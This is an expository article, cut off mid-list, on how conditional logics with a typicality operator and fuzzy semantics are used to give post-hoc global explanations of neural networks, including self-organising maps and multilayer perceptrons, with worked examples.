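# Conditional logic as an explanation of what a neural network has learned

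## Background: statements with exceptions, degrees of membership and neural classifiers

A conditional logic is a formal system for reasoning with statements of the form "if A, then normally B". Such a statement can be true even if some As are not Bs. For example, birds normally fly, even though penguins don't. Philosophers developed these logics to analyse sentences about what would have happened, and computer scientists later adapted them to everyday reasoning from rules of thumb. Since 2020, a group of Italian logicians has also used them to describe what a trained neural network has learned.

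A network that sorts faces by emotion may have millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reasons for its decisions directly from them. Someone who had studied the network might report that "typical happy faces have raised lip corners". They would be right to do so only if the sentence is precise enough to test and, if true, tells us much about the network. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024) tested this sentence in *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality*. It held, at a modest strength, for the faces that the network classed most firmly as happy, but the same claim about happy faces in general failed.

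### Statements that tolerate exceptions

One penguin makes "all birds fly" false. Listing the exceptions does not help much, because after penguins come ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings, and the list has no natural end. People still use the rule successfully.

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added, a property called monotonicity. Reasoning with statements that have exceptions lacks this property. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) illustrates the difference with a bird called Tweety. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, the same person drops that conclusion but still believes that Tweety is a bird and that most birds fly.

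Philosophers had met the same pattern in counterfactuals, sentences about what would be true if something else were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses an example from Nelson Goodman. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may well be true, but adding "in a room without oxygen" makes it false. David Lewis, working roughly in parallel with Robert Stalnaker, explained this by ordering possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. The closest worlds where someone strikes the match contain oxygen, and the match lights. Worlds where someone strikes it without oxygen are further away, and there it stays unlit. The two sentences are about different worlds, so the first can be true even though the second is false.

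Kraus and colleagues applied an ordering of this type to default reasoning, building on a proposal by Yoav Shoham. Their preferential model consists of a set of states, each of which determines which propositions are true, and an ordering ≺ of the states, where s ≺ t means that s is more normal than t. The ordering is a strict partial order, meaning that no state precedes itself, and if s precedes t and t precedes u, then s precedes u. A technical condition, which always holds when the number of states is finite, guarantees that there are always most normal states. The statement "if A, then normally B" is true in the model when B holds in every state that is most normal among those where A holds, whether or not B holds in the less normal ones.

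Three states are enough for the bird example. In the most normal state, the animal is a robin that flies. In the next, it is a penguin that does not fly, and in the least normal, it is a penguin that flies.

- "Birds normally fly" is true. All three states contain a bird, the robin's is the most normal of them, and the robin flies.
- "Penguins normally do not fly" is true. Only the two penguin states count, and in the more normal one the penguin stays on the ground.
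- "All birds fly" is false, because of the grounded penguin.

The ordering accounts for exceptions, so there is no need to list them. The more specific rule about penguins takes precedence for penguins because a question about penguins excludes the robin's state.

These statements also entail others. If a model makes it true that penguins are normally birds, that penguins normally do not fly, and that birds normally fly, then it must also make "birds are normally not penguins" true. To see why, suppose that one of the most normal bird states contained a penguin. No penguin state could be more normal than this one, because the most normal penguin states are also bird states, and one of them would then be a more normal bird state. So this state would be among the most normal penguin states, and its occupant would not fly. But its occupant would also have to fly, because the state is among the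 most normal bird states, which is a contradiction.

Whether As are normally B depends only on the most normal A cases, however few they are, so "normally" does not mean "in most cases". Kraus and colleagues point out that reading it as "the probability of B given A exceeds some threshold below 1" would invalidate some of the inference rules they want to keep. The position of "normally" also matters. In the model above, "Penguins normally fly" is false, while "Normally, an animal either is not a penguin or flies" is true, but only because the most normal animal is a robin. The second statement therefore gives no information about penguins. The truth of a conditional must depend on the A cases, even when they are rare. This is useful for a classifier, since a claim about fearful faces should not be true merely because most faces are not fearful.

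Preferential conditionals are less closely related to Lewis's than the shared name suggests. Lewis's ordering starts from the actual world, so the truth of a counterfactual depends on how things actually are. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, stress that their own conditionals do not vary in this way, because a conditional is true or false in a whole preferential model, whereas a proposition is true or false in a single world. Kraus and colleagues place the link with conditional logic mainly in the formal rules and much less in the meaning. The ordering in a preferential model represents what a reasoner finds normal, and the theory leaves open where it comes from. The work on neural networks derives the ordering from measurements.

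### Concepts, inclusions and typical members

The Italian group writes its statements in a description logic, one of a family of formal languages for describing classes of things and the relations between classes. The group needs only a small part of such a language for networks. This part has a domain Δ, which is a set of individuals, and concepts, each of which names a class of those individuals. Concepts C and D can be combined as C ⊓ D ("C and D") or C ⊔ D ("C or D"), and C can be negated as ¬C ("not C"). For a network, the individuals in Δ are stimuli, meaning the input vectors presented to it.

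A strict inclusion, C ⊑ D, means "all Cs are Ds" and allows no exceptions. To express statements that do allow exceptions, the logic adds the typicality operator T, where T(C) stands for the typical members of C. The typicality inclusion T(C) ⊑ D then means "typical Cs are Ds" or "normally, Cs are Ds". *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) identifies this inclusion with the conditional "if C, then normally D" of Kraus and colleagues. In that paper, the typical Cs are the ones that come first in an ordering of individuals.

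The Italian group replaces the single ordering used by Kraus and colleagues with a separate preference relation for each concept. One animal can then be a more typical horse than another but a less typical zebra. A single ordering would require deciding which animal is more normal overall, and that question has no sensible answer for a network with several output categories.

### Degrees of membership

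So far an individual either belongs to a concept or does not. Faces are seldom so clear-cut, and neither are the outputs of a network. The later papers therefore use fuzzy logic, in which an individual x belongs to a concept C to a degree C(x) between 0 and 1. "And", "or" and "implies" then need arithmetic. Several schemes exist, and the one that matters most here carries the name of the logician Kurt Gödel. For degrees a and b:

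- "a and b" has the degree min{a, b};
- "a or b" has the degree max{a, b};
- "a implies b" has the degree 1 if a ≤ b, and otherwise the degree b.

In their experiments, Alviano and colleagues combine these operations with the negation 1 − a. If a face shows a raised cheek to degree 0.4 and a raised lip corner to degree 0.8, it shows both to degree 0.4 and at least one to degree 0.8.

An inclusion C ⊑ D also has a degree, which is the lowest degree of "C(x) implies D(x)" over all x in the domain. C ⊑ D ≥ 0.6 means that this degree is at least 0.6. The degree of T(C) ⊑ D is defined the same way, with T(C) in place of C. The individuals with the highest degree of C in the domain count as typical and keep that degree in T(C), provided that it is above 0. All other individuals have degree 0 in T(C), and since "0 implies b" always has degree 1, they cannot lower the result.

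A domain of three invented faces shows the difference. The concept au12 stands for the lip corner puller, the muscle people use to smile. The name comes from the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into numbered muscle contractions called action units.

| Face | happiness | au12 | "happiness implies au12" | "T(happiness) implies au12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
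| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Lowest value | | | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The strict inclusion has degree 0, the lowest possible, solely because of face 3, even though that face is barely happy. The typicality inclusion has degree 0.6. The real network gave a similar result. Alviano and colleagues rounded all degrees to fifths and found that T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 2/5 held over their test images, while the strict inclusion happiness ⊑ au12 failed even at 1/5.

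That contrast depends partly on the network and partly on the choice of implication. Under Gödel's implication, the degree of "a implies b" falls to b as soon as a exceeds b by any amount, so a single stimulus with a slight degree of happiness and no mouth movement is enough to make a strict inclusion fail. In the scheme named after Jan Łukasiewicz, "a implies b" has the degree min{1 − a + b, 1}. The three faces then give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and the strict inclusion has degree 0.6, the same as the typicality inclusion, so the table would give no reason to use typicality. The group does have a reason to prefer Gödel's operations, since Alviano and colleagues prove that typicality statements of degree 1 satisfy the standard postulates of default reasoning under Gödel's operations but violate some of them under Łukasiewicz's.

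### What a unit in a network computes

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons. They consist of simple processing units in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. A unit receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

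The result y is the unit's activation, which it sends to the next layer. A common choice for φ is the logistic function, φ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a "happiness" unit took its input directly from a cheek raiser at 0.4 and a lip corner puller at 0.8, with weights 2 and 3 and a bias of −2. The sum would be 0.8 + 2.4 − 2 = 1.2, and the activation about 0.77. It is often convenient to treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1, so that the input to φ is a single weighted sum.

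A training algorithm adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A classifier usually has one output unit for each category, and a high activation in that unit means a confident answer for that category. Hidden units lie between the inputs and the outputs. The labels don't specify the activations of these units, which often have no obvious meaning.

The logical work that follows treats the activations in this equation as degrees of membership, which is possible as long as they lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the output unit for happiness has an activation of 0.77 for a face, the face belongs to the concept happiness to degree 0.77. A unit can be interpreted this way only if it has a name that people understand. The inputs in the emotion experiments have such names because separate software first converts each photograph into the intensities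 of 17 action units, which the network receives instead of the pixels. A network that took raw pixels would have no input called au12 that a logical statement could mention.

### What kind of explanation this is

A description of this sort is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training without changing the network, unlike attempts to build models that people can understand from the outset. Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which account for a single decision, such as why a photograph was classified as happy, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves over a range of inputs. Alviano and colleagues class their method as global because a typicality inclusion requires comparing all the stimuli in the domain to identify the typical ones. The method can also check the properties of a single stimulus, though that is not its main purpose.

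A global explanation of this kind can be incomplete. An earlier overview, *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2023), describes the properties that hold only as "parts of a global explanation". A typicality inclusion covers the strong members of a category but not borderline faces, where a classifier makes many of its mistakes. It also does not identify causes. If typical happy faces have both raised cheeks and raised lip corners (au12), the inclusion for au12 is true even of a network that relies on the cheeks alone. The 2024 article leaves open whether the approach can also supply counterfactual explanations, such as "with a less raised lip corner, this face would not have counted as happy", which one might hope for given Lewis's part in the history.

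A true inclusion provides a short, testable statement about which cases are typical for the network. Psychologists have studied which muscle contractions go with which emotions, so the statement can be checked independently against their findings. If a network's typical happy faces turned out not to be smiling, its owner would have good reason to recheck the training data.

### The research since 2020

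The group's core members are Laura Giordano and Daniele Theseider Dupré at the Università del Piemonte Orientale and Valentina Gliozzi at the Università di Torino. Francesco Bartoli, Marco Botta and Roberto Esposito, also in Turin, and Mario Alviano at the Università della Calabria joined them for the experiments and the computational side. Before the group took an interest in neural networks, Giordano and Gliozzi, with Nicola Olivetti and Gian Luca Pozzato, had been adding the typicality operator to description logics since 2007 so that catalogues of concepts could allow for exceptions.

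In 2020 Giordano and Theseider Dupré introduced a separate preference relation for each concept, at first for collections of stated knowledge. *On a plausible concept-wise multipreference semantics and its relations with self-organising maps* (August 2020) applied the idea to self-organising maps, a type of neural network. A self-organising map is a grid of units that learns, without labelled counterexamples, to place similar inputs close together, and psychologists have proposed it as a model of how people form categories. In the logical interpretation, the closer an input lies to the map's representation of a category, the more typical it is of that category. *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* (2021) added degrees of membership and probabilities based on them.

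In May 2021, Giordano and Theseider Dupré presented a stronger result for multilayer perceptrons at a logic conference. Like a self-organising map, a perceptron can supply the data for a logical model, but its connections can also be read as a set of weighted typicality inclusions. So besides checking a statement about a network against a collection of stimuli, one could try to derive it from the weights.

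Fuzzy description logics are in general undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every question about them. Giordano and Theseider Dupré therefore replaced the continuum of degrees with a finite scale in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022), so that an algorithm could carry out the derivations. In answer set programming (ASP), the user describes a problem by logical rules and a solver searches for the solutions. In 2023 Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré determined how computationally hard the derivations are and wrote encodings that handle larger networks.

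The 2024 article by Alviano and colleagues, published online in November 2023, brings these lines of work together and reports the experiments on emotions. It also allows T(C) to have degrees, as in the table of faces above, whereas the group's earlier fuzzy papers treated typicality as yes or no. This change restores postulates of default reasoning that had failed before.

Later papers extend the logic. The 2024 article suggested adding time to describe how a network's activity changes before it settles, and *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) is a preliminary report on logics that do this. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) moves the typicality operator from description logic to propositional formulas, where T(α) → β means "normally, if α then β". It uses weighted conditionals to reason about the solutions of an answer set program.

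## Building a logical model from a network's activations

To test "typical happy faces have raised lip corners" on a network, someone has to specify which faces the sentence is about, how happy each one is and which of them are typical. Alviano and colleagues build their model in five steps, taking the degrees of happiness and typicality from numbers the network already computes.

1. Choose a finite, non-empty set Δ of stimuli. It can be the training set, the test set, both together or a part of either.
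2. Give a concept name to each unit of interest. Input, hidden and output units all qualify, and the rest of the network can stay nameless.
3. Present every stimulus x to the trained network and record the activation of each named unit. If the unit for concept C has activation y(x), set C(x) = y(x).
4. For each concept, order the stimuli by degree. Stimulus x is more typical of C than x′, written x <_C x′, exactly when C(x) > C(x′).
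5. Take the stimuli at the top of the ordering for C as the typical Cs, and let them keep their degrees.

The last step corresponds to this formula for the typicality operator:

- T(C)(x) = C(x), if C(x) > 0 and no z in Δ has C(z) > C(x);
- T(C)(x) = 0, otherwise.

The result, called the preferential interpretation of the network, is in practice a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each named unit. Fuzzy operations on the columns give the degrees for compound concepts. The table does not use the correct labels of the stimuli, so "typical happy faces" means the faces to which the network gives its highest happiness score, whether or not the people in them were happy.

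The construction also applies to networks with feedback loops if the activations settle to fixed values for every stimulus. However, Alviano and colleagues report experiments only on networks without loops.

Only the stimuli with the highest activation count as typical, so typicality depends on which stimuli are considered. A logistic unit never outputs exactly 0, so a concept attached to one always has a typical member, even if no stimulus activates the unit noticeably. Exact activations seldom tie, so T(C) often contains just one stimulus. Rounding the activations to a truth scale, as the group does for its computations, produces more ties and so puts more stimuli in T(C).

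### Four faces

An example network has two inputs, smile and frown, and one output unit, happy. The output unit has weight +4 on smile, weight −3 on frown, a bias of −1 and the logistic activation function. All three units have concept names, and Δ contains four stimuli.

| Stimulus | smile | frown | Weighted sum | happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.953 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.731 |
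| c | 1 | 1 | 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 1 | −3 − 1 = −4 | 0.018 |

Stimulus a is a plain smile, b is half a smile, c is a smile and a frown at once, and d is a plain frown. The order for happy is a, b, c, d, so T(happy) has degree 0.953 for a and 0 for the others. Gödel's implication then gives the following degrees.

| Stimulus | "happy implies smile" | "T(happy) implies smile" |
|---|---|---|
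| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 1 |

The typicality inclusion T(happy) ⊑ smile holds to degree 1. The strict inclusion happy ⊑ smile has degree 0 because d is happy to degree 0.018 and does not smile at all.

As in the earlier example with three faces, the zero comes from a barely happy face, here d. Without d, the strict inclusion would have degree 0.5, because b is happier (0.731) than it is smiling (0.5). Rounding all degrees to fifths turns d's 0.018 into 0 and gives 2/5, and Łukasiewicz's implication gives about 0.77, both because of b. Product logic, where "u implies v" has degree v/u whenever u exceeds v, gives 0 again. The typicality inclusion has degree 1 under all these choices. Its advantage here is mainly stability, since the degree of the strict inclusion varies from 0 to about 0.77 depending on conventions unrelated to the network.

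The reverse inclusion, T(smile) ⊑ happy, has degree only 0.5 because a and c both smile to degree 1, which makes both typical smiling faces, but the happy unit gives c only 0.5. T(happy) ⊑ smile describes the faces that the network scores highest for happy, while T(smile) ⊑ happy describes how the network responds to the fullest smiles. Predicting the output from a face requires an inclusion like the second, with the facial features on the left.

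### Why degrees replace a global ordering

In *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) also gave a two-valued version, in which a stimulus either belongs to a concept or does not. It belongs to concept C if the unit for C has a nonzero activation, though they note that the threshold could be set elsewhere, for instance at 0.5. The activations still order the stimuli for each concept.

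This version has difficulty with compound concepts. Suppose someone asks whether typical employed students are young. Tom may be a more typical student than Bob but a less typical employee. Both are students and employees, but this alone does not determine which of them is the more typical employed student.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré use Pareto combination to merge the concepts' separate typicality orderings into one global ordering. The user first picks a set of distinguished concepts, and only their orderings count. Stimulus x comes before y in the global ordering when x is more typical than y of at least one distinguished concept and at least as typical as y of all the others. The typical members of C, written T(C), are those that no other member of C precedes.

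Suppose the user distinguishes happy, smile and frown in the example. Every face belongs to happy, because every activation is above 0. Face a comes before b, since it is happier, smiles more and frowns no less, and c comes before d for similar reasons. But a does not come before c, because c is the more typical frown. Both a and c therefore count as typical happy faces, and "typical happy faces do not frown" is false. If the user distinguished only happy and smile, a would be the only typical happy face and the statement would be true. It is odd that which happy faces are typical depends on whether the user also distinguishes frown. The result also depends on the cut. If the cut were 0.5 instead of 0, c would not belong to happy and a would again be the only typical member.

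Degrees make the merger unnecessary. The degree of a compound concept follows from the degrees of its parts, and it orders the stimuli just as activations do for a single unit. For "happy and frown", faces a to d have the degrees 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.018. Face c is therefore the typical case, and T(happy ⊓ frown) ⊑ smile has degree 1. Distinguished concepts are also no longer needed. T(happy) contains only face a, so "typical happy faces do not frown" holds to degree 1. The computation is simpler too, because finding the typical members only requires a search for the highest degree, whereas the global ordering requires comparing pairs of stimuli, which takes a lot of computation when Δ is large.

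A drawback of using the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" is that they compare the activations of different units, which Pareto combination never does. For "happy or frown", faces a to d have degrees 0.953, 0.731, 1 and 1, so the typical cases are c and d. Face a falls short by 0.047, although no face in the set is happier. The global ordering would have selected a and c. Preferring d to a makes sense only if 0.953 on the happy unit represents a lower degree than 1 on the frown input, and training does not guarantee that two units share a scale.

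Letting typical members keep their degrees solves a smaller problem. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also defined a fuzzy version in which ordinary concepts have degrees but T(C) is still yes or no. In that version, face a belongs to T(happy) to degree 1 but to happy to degree 0.953, so under Gödel's implication T(happy) ⊑ happy has degree 0.953. "Typical happy faces are happy" should be fully true, and it is in the graded version, because a belongs to T(happy) and happy to the same degree.

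### Self-organising maps

The group interpreted self-organising maps before perceptrons, in *On a plausible concept-wise multipreference semantics and its relations with self-organising maps*. For these maps, the orderings come from distances instead of activations.

Each unit of a map has a weight vector with as many components as an input. The best-matching unit for an input x is the unit whose weight vector lies closest to x. Training moves that vector towards x, along with the vectors of its neighbours on the grid:

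new weight vector = w + η · h · (x − w)

Here w is the old weight vector, η is the learning rate, and h is 1 for the best-matching unit and falls towards 0 for units further from it on the grid. After training, the map represents a category C by the best-matching units of C's known members.

Gliozzi and Plunkett, in *Grounding Bayesian accounts of numerosity and variability effects in a similarity-based framework*, use this representation to predict whether a new stimulus y will count as a member of C. They divide two distances to obtain a relative distance, rd:

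rd(y, C) = (distance from y to the nearest best-matching unit of C) / (largest distance from a known member of C to its own best-matching unit)

The denominator of the relative distance, rd(y, C), measures how coarsely the map represents the category. The generalisation degree, e^(−rd(y, C)), measures how strongly the map tends to classify y as a C. Suppose y is 5 away from the nearest best-matching unit, and the largest distance between a known member and its own best-matching unit is 2. The relative distance is then 2.5 and the degree about 0.08. In a coarser map, where that largest distance is 5, the same y has a relative distance of 1 and a degree of about 0.37.

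*A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* builds three logical readings on these quantities.

In the preferential reading, a stimulus belongs to category C if it is no further from the category's representation than the furthest known member, and closer stimuli are more typical. The domain also includes the weight vectors of the best-matching units, which is possible because they have the same form as inputs. Their distance from the category is 0, so they are its most typical members. The typical elephant is therefore usually a prototype the map formed during training, whereas in a perceptron's interpretation it is always one of the chosen stimuli.

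Compound concepts again need a global ordering, here adjusted so that when two orderings conflict, the one for the more specific concept prevails. For example, one penguin may be typical of penguins but a poor example of a bird, while another is odd for a penguin but more like other birds. Plain Pareto combination would leave the two unranked. The adjustment ranks the typical penguin first, which is correct when the question is about birds that are penguins.

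One example statement in the paper is that typical elephants are big animals. To test it, one checks whether all the best-matching units for elephants lie within the category of big animals. According to the paper, such a statement should hold even when there are baby elephants, which would make the strict inclusion false. But if a baby elephant in the training data has its own best-matching unit, that unit also has distance 0 and counts as fully typical, so the typicality inclusion can be false too. The test also uses only the ordering for elephants, whereas the definition of T uses the global ordering, which can admit further typical members, as it did with face c.

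The fuzzy reading uses the generalisation degree as the degree of membership, C(x) = e^(−rd(x, C)). Best-matching units for C have degree 1, and the worst-represented known member has degree 1/e, or about 0.37. More distant stimuli have lower degrees, which never reach 0. For each category, the stimuli are ordered as in the preferential reading, because dividing all the distances by a fixed number and applying a decreasing function cannot change which of two stimuli is closer.

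For the probabilistic reading, the paper borrows a definition from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. If p(x) is the probability of encountering stimulus x, the probability of a fuzzy concept C is the sum of C(x)p(x) over all stimuli. The probability of C given x is then C(x)p(x)/p(x), which equals C(x). If all stimuli are equally probable, the probability of x given C is C(x) divided by the sum of C's values over all stimuli, so a broader category makes each of its members less probable. This derivation shows that one can consistently treat the degrees as probabilities, but not that those probabilities are accurate, because it works for any function with values between 0 and 1. For example, a degree of 0.37 need not mean that 37% of such stimuli belong to the category.

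### The link to human categories

Psychology provides better support for the generalisation degree. Roger Shepard described how people's willingness to extend a category to a new case decays exponentially with the case's distance from a known example. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended his account to cover several examples. They described how people generalise less outside a given range as they see more examples within it (the numerosity effect), and generalise more when the examples are more varied (the variability effect). Bayesian models explain both effects, which psychologists took as an argument against theories that rely on similarity alone.

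Gliozzi and Plunkett reproduce both effects using only distances. In their simplest simulation, a map of nine units learned a category from two examples, at 50 and 60 on a line. They measured the generalisation degree at test points well outside the examples, over 100 runs per condition. At the rightmost point, it averaged 0.05 with these two examples, 0.03 with six examples in the same range, and 0.28 with two examples at 30 and 60. The denominator of the relative distance accounts for these differences. Extra examples in the same range let the map represent the category more precisely, so the denominator shrinks and the same distance gives a larger relative distance. More varied examples have the opposite effect.

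That map had unusual training settings so that it could learn from a single presentation of each example. Gliozzi and Plunkett therefore repeated the test with two-dimensional stimuli, a map of 25 units, standard settings and ten additional categories. The numerosity condition lowered the average degree from 0.33 to 0.13, and the variability condition raised it from 0.08 to 0.26. Both changes were in the same direction as in people. However, the stimuli were points in one or two dimensions, and Gliozzi and Plunkett are unsure how easily their method would handle several categories with a more complex structure.

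These results give some independent motivation for the degrees in the fuzzy reading of a map, but not for those in the reading of a perceptron. Gliozzi and Plunkett argue that networks trained by backpropagation, the usual method for perceptrons, cannot explain the two effects, because such networks need many examples, including negative ones. The logical interpretation of a perceptron therefore has to be judged by how well it describes the network, without support from psychological research on categories.

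### What carries over to any model that scores inputs

*A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* predicts that the approach will extend to other networks, through either activations or distances. The definition requires only a finite set of cases and, for each concept, a function that gives every case a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't refer to layers or connections, so it also applies to a decision forest that reports the share of trees voting for each class, or to a panel of people rating faces. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* uses no learned model, since its cases are the solutions of a logic program.

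The probabilistic reading also applies here. If the four faces in the example are equally probable, the probability of happy is the average of the four activations, about 0.55.

This generality limits what one can learn about a particular network from its interpretation. Two networks that produce the same activations for the named units on Δ have the same interpretation, however much they differ internally. A network's structure matters only when one reads its weights as conditionals.

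The minimum degree attached to an inclusion depends on the scale of the activations as well as their ordering, whereas the choice of typical members for a single unit depends only on the ordering. For example, doubling the weights and the bias of the happy unit changes the activations of faces a to d to 0.998, 0.881, 0.5 and 0.0003. The ordering is unchanged, a is still the typical happy face, and no face has crossed the 0.5 mark. But the inclusion T(¬frown) ⊑ happy, "typical faces without a frown are happy", rises from degree 0.73 to 0.88, because b is one of the typical faces without a frown. This dependence on scale is a bigger problem for units whose activations have no upper limit, which are common in modern networks. These activations fall outside the definition until someone rescales them, and different ways of rescaling can give different degrees.

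### Hidden units and their names

The construction gives hidden units concept names, just as it does input and output units. Giordano and Theseider Dupré acknowledge that the meaning of hidden units is usually unknown, and they use a famous early network to illustrate what one could do if that meaning were known.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained this network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The input is a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and the output is the person or people who complete the statement. Each person and each relationship has its own input unit. Six hidden units re-encode the input person, another six re-encode the relationship, and two further hidden layers lead to the output. Hinton trained the network twice, from different starting weights,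 on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in the other.

The sample statement from Giordano and Theseider Dupré is

T(Old₁ ⊓ Husband) ⊑ Old₂

or "normally, if person 1 is old and the relationship is 'has husband', then person 2 is old". Husband is an input unit, while Old₁ and Old₂ are hidden units. For each stimulus, the degree of Old₁ ⊓ Husband is the lower of the two activations. Husband is 0 for every other relationship, which leaves only the women with husbands. The woman who activates Old₁ most strongly provides the typical case, and the inclusion holds to degree 1 if Old₂ is at least as active in that case.

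In Hinton's paper, however, this rule is a hypothetical example, which he used to explain what he called a micro-inference before describing what the network had learned. When he examined the six units for person 1 after training, the first mainly separated English from Italian people, the second encoded the person's generation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family. The generation unit is the closest match for Old₁, but someone would first have to find it and check whether older people activate it more or less. If they activate it less, the right concept is its negation. The middle generation produced intermediate activity in this unit, which suits degrees of membership well. The two-valued version with its cut at 0 would classify everybody as old, because Hinton's units are logistic and their outputs are always above 0.

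Hinton also suggested a way to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" what old means, which is to specify the set of people for whom a unit is active instead of assigning the unit a meaning. The preferential interpretation does this in graded form, since a concept is only its column of degrees, though Hinton himself saw no use for fuzzy set theory here. Replacing Old₁ with "unit 2" throughout would not change the degree of any inclusion. The names matter when a person reads the result. "Typical cases of unit 2 with Husband are cases of unit 31" may be true, but a reader learns nothing from it, and a badly chosen name can make a true statement misleading.

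Some properties have no unit of their own. None of the six units for person 1 encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He thought this was probably because each of the 12 relationships already determines the sex of person 2, which makes the sex of person 1 redundant. A logical model can still refer to women in this network by joining the input units for the 12 women with "or", because every person has an input unit. If a property is spread over several hidden units as a pattern of activity, combining those units with "and", "or" and "not" may capture the pattern only roughly.

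Another line of research tries to label hidden units automatically. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses concept induction to search for a description-logic expression that covers the images that activate a unit and none of the images that don't. The vocabulary comes from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia's categories. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports labels such as "building" for one unit and "footboard ⊓ chain" for another. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) applies the method at three depths of a network, with background knowledge drawn from measurements of image patches.

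Concept induction produces output in the same family of languages as the typicality inclusions, so the two are easy to combine. But if the label "building" describes only the images that activate a unit most strongly, it supports only a typicality inclusion, T(unit) ⊑ building. It does not show that every image with some activation contains a building. Renaming the unit "building" and reading its intermediate activations as degrees of being a building therefore assumes more than the label supports.

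## Reading the weights as a weighted set of conditionals

A network's preferential interpretation leaves out its weights, but Giordano and Theseider Dupré also proposed a translation that starts from them. It turns each connection in a trained network into a weighted typicality inclusion, and the whole network into a list of these.

### From connections to conditionals

For the translation, every unit needs a concept name, including the hidden units. If unit j sends its activation to unit k over a connection with weight w, the list contains

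T(Cₖ) ⊑ Cⱼ, with weight w

or "typical Cₖs are Cⱼs, w". The conditional runs against the direction of the signal. It starts from the receiving unit and treats the sending unit as one of its properties. A positive weight marks the property as plausible for the category, and a negative weight marks it as implausible.

A bias acts as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. The property for that input is ⊤ ("top"), to which everything belongs to degree 1, so a bias of b on unit k becomes T(Cₖ) ⊑ ⊤ with weight b. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) uses conditionals of this form wherever a sum needs a constant term.

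The happy unit from the example with four faces becomes three conditionals:

- T(happy) ⊑ smile, +4
- T(happy) ⊑ frown, −3
- T(happy) ⊑ ⊤, −1

No conditional starts from smile or frown, because input units have no incoming connections.

Such a list is a weighted knowledge base. A weighted knowledge base can also contain strict inclusions and facts about named individuals, but the translation produces neither.

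The weight of a conditional can be any real number, and it determines how much the property contributes to a sum. It is different from the minimum degree in a statement, such as 0.6 in T(happy) ⊑ smile ≥ 0.6.

### The weight sum

Alviano and colleagues explain the sum with a small knowledge base that a person might write by hand:

- Typical birds fly (+20), have wings (+50) and have feathers (+50).
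- Typical penguins are birds (+100), fly (−70) and are black (+50).

Let D₁, …, Dₘ be the properties listed for a concept C, with weights w₁, …, wₘ. The weight of an individual x with respect to C is

- W(x) = w₁D₁(x) + … + wₘDₘ(x), if C(x) > 0;
- W(x) = −∞, otherwise.

Each property counts in proportion to the degree to which x has it. Anything that is not a C at all gets the value −∞, which ranks it below everything that is a C to some degree.

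Reddy is red, flies, and has wings and feathers, all to degree 1. Opus has wings and feathers to degree 1, is black to degree 0.8, and does not fly. The example also assumes that Reddy is a bird to degree 1 and a penguin to degree 0.2, and that Opus is both to degree 0.8.

| | Reddy | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| W for Bird | 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 | 0 + 50 + 50 = 100 |
| W for Penguin | 100 − 70 + 0 = 30 | 0.8 × 100 − 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 120 |

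Reddy should therefore be the more typical bird and Opus the more typical penguin. The sums for Penguin use the degrees for Bird, just as a unit in a later layer uses the previous layer's activations.

The method of adding up numbers attached to conditionals predates its use for neural networks. Giordano and Theseider Dupré relate their sum to earlier work by Gabriele Kern-Isberner, who added up penalty points for the conditionals that a case violates. They instead add up the weights of the conditionals that a case satisfies, with a separate sum for each concept.

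### Three ways to tie degrees to sums

Nothing so far connects Reddy's sum of 120 with his degree of 1 as a bird. Alviano and colleagues define three kinds of model, which differ in how they make this connection. For every concept C that has weighted conditionals, and for all individuals x and y:

- in a **faithful** model, if C(x) > C(y), then W(x) > W(y);
- in a **coherent** model, C(x) > C(y) exactly when W(x) > W(y);
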